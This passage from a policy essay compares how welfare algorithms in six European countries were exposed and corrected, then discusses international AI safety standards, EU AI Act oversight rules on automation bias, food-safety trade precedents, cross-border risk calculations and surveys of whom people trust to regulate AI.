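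The evidence of harm is weaker in Denmark than in Sweden. The Danish agency gave Amnesty partly blacked-out documents on a few models and refused all requests for the data needed to test them for bias. Amnesty could therefore show which criteria the models used, but not how often they wrongly flagged each group. The agency says its checks are proportionate, have a clear purpose and comply with the law.

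Danish oversight works better before a system is in use than afterwards. Küçüksu and Olsen, in the Danish journal Politica, describe a "digital graveyard" of publicly funded AI systems that authorities shelved before using them, partly because the data protection authority had objected. But Amnesty found that the same authority lacks the power to look for problems in systems already in use. Danish law also doesn't require officials to tell people that an algorithm prompted a case against them.

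The parliamentary ombudsman offers another check. In a case connected with a survey of AI use, the ombudsman criticised the benefits agency and asked it to reopen the matter (Folketingets Ombudsmand, *Myndigheder kan ikke generelt undlade at ekstrahere forkerte oplysninger*, 2025). The ombudsman held that authorities can't generally withhold factual information on the grounds that it is wrong or out of date, which helps people who already know what to ask for.

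### Poland, Spain and France

From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer-based questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles. The profile determined what help they could get, and people rated furthest from finding work could get very little. Clerks could change the profile but did so in fewer than one case in 100. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, published a critical study in 2015 and went to court over access to the scoring rules.

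Poland's human rights commissioner challenged the profiling law before the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in 2018 that the government should have set out the use of personal data in a statute, not a ministerial regulation. The government abolished profiling the next year, but the ruling didn't settle whether the profiles were fair.

Spain's BOSCO software decides whether a household qualifies for a discount on its electricity bill. It started in 2017, and by 2019 Civio had found that it was rejecting people who were entitled to the discount, including some widowed pensioners. Civio asked for the source code, and the government refused, citing intellectual property and security. Two courts sided with the government before the Supreme Court ordered access in September 2025, about six years after Civio first sued. Outsiders could find the errors by comparing the software's answers with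 the published rules, but they needed the code to find out what caused them.

France's family benefits fund has scored its recipients for risk since about 2010. The scores cover around half the population, according to Lighthouse Reports. France's rights ombudsman criticised the targeting of fraud checks in 2017, but the scoring continued. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, obtained the code of older versions and published its analysis in late 2023, and Le Monde and Lighthouse Reports published theirs soon afterwards. The analyses found that low income, unemployment and certain benefits all raised a person's score. In October 2024, 15 organisations asked France's highest administrative court to stop the scoring.

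### Whether trusting countries were slower

On average, the public took longer to learn of the problem in the high-trust countries, but the comparison is weak. It took about five years in the Netherlands, 11 in Sweden and 11 in Denmark, an average of nine, compared with one year in Poland, two in Spain and 13 in France, an average of just over five. These times are counted from the start of the system, or of the agency in Denmark's case. SyRI is excluded because its law was public from the beginning. When each high-trust country is paired with each low-trust one, the high-trust country was slower in six of the nine pairs, while chance alone would give between four and five.

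The type of system explains the dates better than trust does. In Poland and Spain, every applicant knew that a decision had been made about them and could compare it with the rules or with a neighbour's result. The other four systems picked people for fraud checks without telling them. France took the longest of these four. Its people trust one another far less than Swedes or Danes do, but that didn't help them notice a score that nobody had told them about.

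Clerks in Poland, one of the least trusting countries in the EU, also deferred to the software and accepted almost every profile it produced. They may have trusted it or lacked the time or nerve to overrule it, but the result for unemployed people was the same either way.

The responses after publication slightly favor the optimists' view that trust helps bring quicker remedies. The Swedish agency withdrew its model within about eight months, and the Dutch government began compensating parents about two years after the first press reports. Poland took four years to abolish profiling, and in Spain, Civio needed six years to win access to the code. But Denmark's agency conceded nothing, so trust among citizens doesn't guarantee a quick remedy.

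Sweden also did badly on the stricter measure, the time from the first official warning to the day the system stopped, which was nine years, from 2016 to 2025. Pessimists can reasonably cite this delay, because three official bodies or officers had raised concerns and nobody forced the agency to act. Politicians might have taken up the warnings sooner if people had trusted the agency less, though French politicians did not stop the scoring after their ombudsman's criticism in 2017.

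Norris's explanation, that correction depends on whether outsiders can get evidence, fits these cases best. Each breakthrough came when someone obtained evidence the responsible body had withheld: the ISF's dataset in Sweden, the memo in the Netherlands, and older code in France. Access laws helped, but mostly after years of refusals or through a different office. Courts did well when claimants could challenge a whole system, as with SyRI and in Poland, and badly when Dutch parents appealed one by one. On the third view of trust, the Swedish public was wrong to trust this one agency but right to trust the inspectorate that released its data.

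### What the cases can't test

These cases include only failures that came to light, so a careless country can look quick to correct its mistakes. Suppose two countries each have ten faulty systems. Reporters in country A find eight of them, after an average of ten years, because some were well hidden. Reporters in country B find only the two most obvious, after two years. Going by known cases, country B corrects its mistakes five times as fast, although eight of its faulty systems are still running.

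Exposure also depends on a free press, which all six countries have. They are all EU members, with the same data protection law and access to the European Court of Human Rights. None is like India or Nigeria, where trust in AI is highest, so the cases compare countries by trust between people and provide little evidence about trust in AI. Foreign or international groups helped expose some of the failures. Lighthouse Reports investigated the Swedish, Danish and French systems, and Amnesty investigated the Danish one, so the dates of exposure partly reflect when outsiders chose to look at a country.

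Welfare algorithms are also much easier to oversee than advanced general-purpose AI. A public agency runs each one for a single purpose and can check a random sample of cases to measure its error rate. A general-purpose model has millions of users in many countries, most of its uses have no list of correct answers to check against, and its developer is usually a private company abroad. The welfare systems harmed families one at a time, so stopping them even after a decade protected later applicants. A single large failure of an advanced system might do its damage before anyone could stop it.

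## What the differences imply for international safety standards

Most countries rely on AI models built by companies in the United States or China, so they depend partly on other governments' rules for their safety. International standards are one way for countries to share the work of writing rules. Committees of experts write these standards so that products and procedures can meet the same requirements in different countries. They are usually voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

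A standard for AI can specify how developers test a system, what they document, what the people overseeing it must be able to do, and how much risk is acceptable. The first three are largely technical. The acceptable level of risk depends on what people will tolerate, so differences in trust between countries cause the most difficulty in setting it.

### Where the standards stand in December 2026

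| What a standard can fix | Main documents | State |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods | ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI | In development |
| Documentation and management | ISO/IEC 42001; EN 18286 on quality management | Published |
| Human oversight | European draft prEN 18229-3; ISO/IEC 42105 | Drafts |
| Acceptable risk | European draft prEN 18228 on risk management | Draft; the EU AI Act gives no numerical limit |

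ISO and IEC, the two largest international standards bodies, share a committee on AI. By July 2026 it had published 44 standards and was working on 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), describes how organisations of any size that provide or use AI should assign responsibility for it, assess risks, keep records and audit themselves. European and British bodies adopted it in 2026 without changing its requirements, according to BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026).

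Auditors can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, and another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the auditors. A certificate shows that a company manages AI in an orderly way, but it is weak evidence that its products are safe, because a company could set itself a lax target, document it carefully and meet it.

The European standards matter more legally. A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the European Commission has reviewed and listed in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the AI Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested these standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. The European standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025.

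The delay in producing harmonised standards was one reason the EU amended the AI Act in 2026. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring now start in December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices start in August 2028. The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, appeared in October 2026, and the others are still in development.

The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. It directs their developers to a code of practice, which doesn't give them the same legal benefit as following a standard would. European standards are therefore least advanced for the models whose failures could most easily spread across borders. In October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the average time to write a standard from six years to four (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026),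 which is about as long as ChatGPT has existed.

National AI safety institutes can work faster because they don't need dozens of countries to approve a text. Ten members formed an international network of these institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In late 2025 the network changed its name to emphasise measurement and evaluation. Its members share test methods and try them out together, as in a 2025 exercise that tested models in ten languages. But the network can't require a developer or a government to do anything. Kenya was the only emerging economy among the founders, so the countries where people trust AI most had little part in designing the network's first tests.

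The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025 to publish a yearly summary of the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. Its 40 members serve as individuals. The panel's mandate excludes military AI and bars it from prescribing policy. The panel could give countries a shared account of the evidence, but it can't set a limit on risk.

### A common limit or common tests

Countries could agree on one limit for how risky an AI system may be, or they could agree only on the tests and let each country decide what result is good enough.

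Suppose a tool that reads chest scans misses 3% of tumours on an agreed test. Germany might allow at most 2%, because its patients can see a radiologist instead. Nigeria might allow 5%, because many patients there would otherwise have nobody to read the scan. Both decisions could be sensible. With a common test, the manufacturer needs to test the tool only once, and each government can see what the other has accepted.

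Separate limits also let countries act on different public attitudes. But a government shouldn't base its limit on a trust survey, because scores from different countries are hard to compare, and a person's willingness to trust AI doesn't show how many missed tumours she would accept.

### The precedent in food safety

Food regulators have used a version of common tests with national limits since 1995, under the World Trade Organization's (WTO) agreement on food safety and animal and plant health. The agreement refers to the standards of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which is run by two UN agencies and sets limits on things like pesticide residues. The WTO presumes that a country applying Codex standards complies with the agreement.

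A country may choose a stricter level of protection if it has scientific grounds. It must carry out a risk assessment that reasonably supports its rule, treat similar risks consistently, and restrict trade no more than necessary. If the evidence is insufficient, it can adopt a provisional rule, but it must look for better evidence and review the rule within a reasonable time.

The best-known dispute was about beef. Europe banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, while Codex voted in 1995, by 33 to 29, to accept several of the hormones as safe when farmers used them properly. The United States and Canada challenged the ban. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that Europe had the right to aim for more protection than Codex offered, but that its risk assessments did not support the ban. Europe kept the ban anyway, and the United States put punitive tariffs on about $117 million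 of European goods a year. In a 2009 settlement, Europe agreed to import more hormone-free beef.

In another case, in 1998, the Appellate Body ruled against Australia under the rule about consistency. Australia kept out uncooked salmon to protect its fish from disease, but admitted live ornamental fish and herring for use as bait, which were at least as risky. A similar rule for AI would stop a government from banning a foreign chatbot on safety grounds while allowing a domestic one with the same test results.

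The beef case shows that shared science doesn't make publics agree. European consumers distrusted hormones before and after the ruling, and their governments accepted retaliatory tariffs rather than lift the ban. The system still helped, because it forced Europe to state its reasons and limited the dispute.

The food agreement has two weaknesses as a precedent for AI. First, it depends on evidence, which is plentiful for residues in meat but scarce for the worst harms that advanced AI might do, so most national limits on those harms would have to be provisional. Second, it deals mainly with countries that are too strict. It protects exporters from unjustified bans and lets importing countries protect themselves at the border, but it does not require a country to keep its own risks low for the sake of its neighbours.

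### Why national limits fail when harm crosses borders

A country that accepts risky scan-reading tools harms mainly its own patients. But if a developer loses control of a model that can carry out large cyberattacks, or someone uses a model to make a dangerous pathogen, the victims could be anywhere.

Suppose ten countries each have AI developers, and a serious accident in any of them would harm all ten. Nine countries allow a 0.1% chance of an accident per year, and the tenth allows 2%. If accidents in different countries are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is:

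1 − (0.999⁹ × 0.98) ≈ 0.029, or 2.9%

The tenth country contributes 69% of this risk (2 / (9 × 0.1 + 2)). People in each strict country have accepted a 0.1% risk from their own developers but face 2.9% in total. The table shows how little they can reduce that total alone.

| Limit in nine countries | Limit in the tenth | Chance of an accident in one year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
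| 0.1% | 2% | 2.9% | 25% |
| 0.01% | 2% | 2.1% | 19% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 10% |

If the nine strict countries made their developers ten times safer, the total risk would fall only to 2.1%. Bringing the tenth country within the ordinary limit would reduce it to 1%, probably at much lower cost.

The tenth country may have no reason to strengthen its rules. Suppose an accident would cost each country 400, and weak rules save the tenth country 10 a year. The extra 1.9 percentage points of risk cost it 7.6 a year on average, so it gains from weak rules, but they cost the ten countries 76 a year in total. Even a well-informed government that its citizens fully trust could therefore choose rules that leave the ten countries worse off overall.

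The calculation assumes that accidents in different countries are independent. If they had a common cause, such as a flaw in a test that every developer uses, the chance of at least one would be lower, but never below the tenth country's 2%. A larger problem is that nobody can measure a yearly risk of 0.1% for an accident that has never happened, so a common limit would have to be based on something observable. For example, every country could forbid the release of any model that, on an agreed test, gives substantial help with making a pathogen, unless the developer has put specified safeguards in place.

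International standards probably need to differ by type of harm. Countries can set their own limits for AI in hiring, lending or medicine, as long as they use the same tests, but harms that cross borders need a shared minimum standard. For those harms, public opinion in most countries matters less than the rules in the few with leading AI developers, especially the United States and China.

### Human oversight under Article 14

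Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the habit of relying too readily on a machine. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier say they believe this is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias. The provision could affect many products, since the Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market would be high-risk.

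Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard against it. VDE, a German engineering association, lists preventing automation bias among the aims of human oversight, but Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of it. A benefits clerk may know about automation bias and still approve the hundredth file of the day without reading it.

Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that only providers have to make awareness of automation bias possible, while deployers, the act's term for organisations that use the system, must appoint competent overseers. But the bias occurs in the deployer's organisation, and depends partly on motivation and on how the deployer arranges the work. If a hospital gives a nurse 20 seconds for each alert, even the best on-screen warning can fail. It is also hard to prove that automation bias affected a decision, because often nobody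 knows what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that harmonised standards should refer to the current state of research on automation bias.

The draft European standard on human oversight could go further than the law. The contents list of the German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), includes one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. Together they take up less than a page, so they can't contain much detail on how to test or whom to recruit. The draft also describes three kinds of oversight: reviewing decisions afterwards, stepping in when the system raises an alert, and watching it continuously. German organisations could comment until 7 October 2026.

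The choice of people to test could matter a great deal. Suppose a tool for screening loan applications gets 5% of cases wrong. In country A, overseers catch 80% of the errors, so 1% of final decisions are wrong. In country B, they catch 40%, so 3% are wrong. Applicants in country B are three times as likely to get a wrong decision, even though the design is identical. To match country A's 1% without changing country B's overseers, the provider would have to reduce the tool's error rate from 5% to about 1.7%.

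A provider can't predict from national trust scores how many of a tool's errors local users will catch, because how much people say they trust AI is a poor guide to how much they check its output. Language may be a better guide, since the same bilingual people relied on a chatbot's confident answers more often in Japanese than in English. The standard should therefore require tests with local users. Testers would recruit people who do the job the tool is meant for, give them realistic cases in their own language with their usual time limits, and plant errors in some of the tool's output. They would count how many planted errors people catch and how many correct outputs they reject.

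A one-off test will probably overstate how vigilant people are, because they know someone is watching. Deployers could also plant errors during normal work. Some airports already do this with baggage screeners. The X-ray software occasionally adds the image of a fake weapon to a real bag and records whether the screener notices.

Trade law offers some support for testing with local users. In the beef dispute, the Appellate Body held that a risk assessment can cover "risk in human societies as they actually exist" as well as risk in a laboratory. Europe could therefore consider the chance that farmers would misuse the hormones. By the same reasoning, a government could consider the chance that its clerks won't check an AI system. The AI Act applies a similar idea to data. Under Article 10, training and test data must reflect the geographical and behavioural setting in which people will use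 the system, as far as its purpose requires, but there is no equivalent rule for the people who oversee it.

Local tests are a burden, especially for small companies. If each of the 27 EU countries required its own, a provider could no longer approve a product once for the whole market. Testing by language and occupation instead of by country would take fewer rounds, and countries could accept one another's results. A tool for radiologists in Austria and Germany would probably need one test, while a tool for benefits clerks in Estonia and Portugal would probably need two.

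### Whom people trust to regulate AI

Governments and companies usually adopt standards without asking the public. Companies follow EU rules to sell in Europe, whether or not Brazilians trust the EU. But public trust matters when a standard visibly inconveniences people, such as by delaying a popular product because it failed a test designed abroad.

| Survey | Trust the EU | Trust the US | Trust China |
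|---|---|---|---|
| 25 countries, 2025 | 53% | 37% | 27% |
| Seven middle-income countries, 2026 | 34% | 35% | 43% |

The figures are the median shares of people who trust each power to regulate AI. The first row comes from Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025), and the second from Pew's 2026 survey, as The News International reported it. *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, presented the newer result as a Chinese lead across 12 countries and regions.

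The two rows cover different countries, so the 16-point difference doesn't show that trust in China rose. Many of the 25 countries in the first survey are rich countries where few people trust China, including the United States (13%) and Japan (7%). Even in 2025, more people trusted China than distrusted it in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia. In 2026, China was more trusted than either the EU or the United States in countries including Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. Public First's 15-country poll of June 2026 found the opposite order on trust, although most of its 18,000 respondents thought China was ahead of the United States in AI capability (Constantin, 2026, *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*).

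The answers also seem to depend more on what people think of each power than on how it regulates AI. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trust it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. For China, the figures are 55% and 21%. In Poland, 61% of people who like the EU trust it on AI, compared with 17% of those who don't. Moira Fagan of Pew thinks China's improving image in many middle-income countries probably raised its scores on AI. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (Miner, 2026) reports that China's image has improved recently while America's has worsened.

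Divisions within countries are just as wide. In Australia, 53% of people on the right trust the United States to regulate AI, compared with 15% on the left. In Germany, 43% of supporters of the right-wing AfD party trust the EU on AI, compared with 78% of other Germans. In Spain, 54% of adults under 35 trust China on AI, compared with 21% of those aged 50 and over. An election could therefore change which foreign standards a government is willing to accept.

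No power is trusted widely enough to write AI standards for everyone. The EU comes closest. Majorities trust it to regulate AI in Nigeria, Kenya, Indonesia, Australia and Canada, but a third or fewer do in Mexico, Argentina and Brazil. The popularity of a standard known as European, American or Chinese will depend on the popularity of its sponsor. This is probably less of a problem for standards from ISO and IEC, though Pew didn't ask about them. Letting each country's own institute repeat the tests would also help, since people generally trust their own country to regulate AI more than they trust the United States or China.

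### Whether common standards export Western priorities

Critics of common standards argue that they would spread the values of the rich countries that dominate the committees. There is some evidence that people in different countries want different things from AI. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia, using 11 principles, such as privacy, dignity and solidarity, from an earlier review of 84 ethical frameworks.

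One study used a discrete choice experiment, in which people repeatedly choose between products that differ in several features. If people often give up transparency to get privacy, for example, they presumably value privacy more. This method suits comparisons between countries better than a rating scale, because respondents can't simply agree with everything.

Overall, people cared most about privacy, fairness and transparency, and less about sustainability and solidarity. But priorities varied considerably between the four countries and between medical, financial and educational uses. The researchers conclude that a single global ethical framework may not appeal equally to people everywhere.

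The experiment supports letting countries weigh privacy against transparency for themselves. It is weaker evidence against a common limit on catastrophic accidents, which people in all four countries presumably want to avoid. The sample was small, at about 200 people per country, and 47% of participants fell into a group with no clear preference for any principle except responsibility. Carroll and colleagues describe this group as deferring to regulators, though some members may have answered without paying attention. If the group does defer to regulators, it matters more who writes the standards.

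A more specific complaint is that companies, whichever country they come from, write the standards. A non-governmental organisation told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that big technology companies dominate the European AI standards committee. It also said that the committee doesn't publish its minutes, and that the Commission hadn't made the standards bodies disclose who sits on the committee and whose interests they represent. In November 2026 the Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She noted that the Commission reviews the substance of each standard before approving it, but urged it to press the standards bodies to be more open.

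Openness would address only part of the complaint, because attending committee meetings for years takes money and staff that a consumer group in Dhaka doesn't have. Codex has had a similar problem, and since 2003 a trust fund has helped poorer countries take part in its work. Chinese experts already participate in the ISO and IEC committee on AI, so its standards are not purely Western. The larger gap in participation is in countries such as Nigeria and India, whose people are among the most willing to rely on AI and would be exposed first if the tests missed something.

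Rejecting common tests would also hurt the countries that critics want to protect. A government without its own testing institute would have to accept whatever the developer told it. A country can use common tests without adopting European limits, and if the standard required tests in Yoruba or Bengali, the country would learn how well a model works in those languages.

### Whether national standards invite a race to the bottom

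The opposite objection is that governments free to choose their own limits will loosen them to attract AI companies. Public opinion might not prevent this, since people in some of the countries that trust AI most see less need for rules.

For products sold abroad, competition can also raise standards. Carmakers that wanted to sell in California had to meet its strict emission rules, and other states later adopted them. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect. An AI company that wants European customers has a similar reason to meet European rules, and may find it cheaper to build one version for every market. This incentive is strongest when the market with strict rules is large and the company can't easily make a separate version for markets with looser ones.

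Rules on market access give much weaker protection against accidents during development. A company can train a dangerous model in a country with weak rules and use it only inside the company. European product rules would then give it little reason to be careful, though an accident could still harm Europeans.

Groups of willing countries may act first. In September 2026 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, promised to work on AI safety with Canada, Britain and other allies, The News International reports. Such a group could agree on a common limit fairly quickly. But if the United States or China stayed out, the group would be like the nine strict countries in the example. Its members would make their own developers safer, but most of the risk would come from elsewhere.

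The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, dealt with the same difficulty. Any country's emissions harmed everyone, so the treaty set common limits. It restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and later paid for their switch to substitutes. An AI treaty could similarly restrict sales of advanced chips to countries that refuse common tests, and help poorer members pay for testing. But it would lack two advantages of the ozone treaty, which were that governments could count tonnes of a chemical and that manufacturers soon had substitutes to sell.
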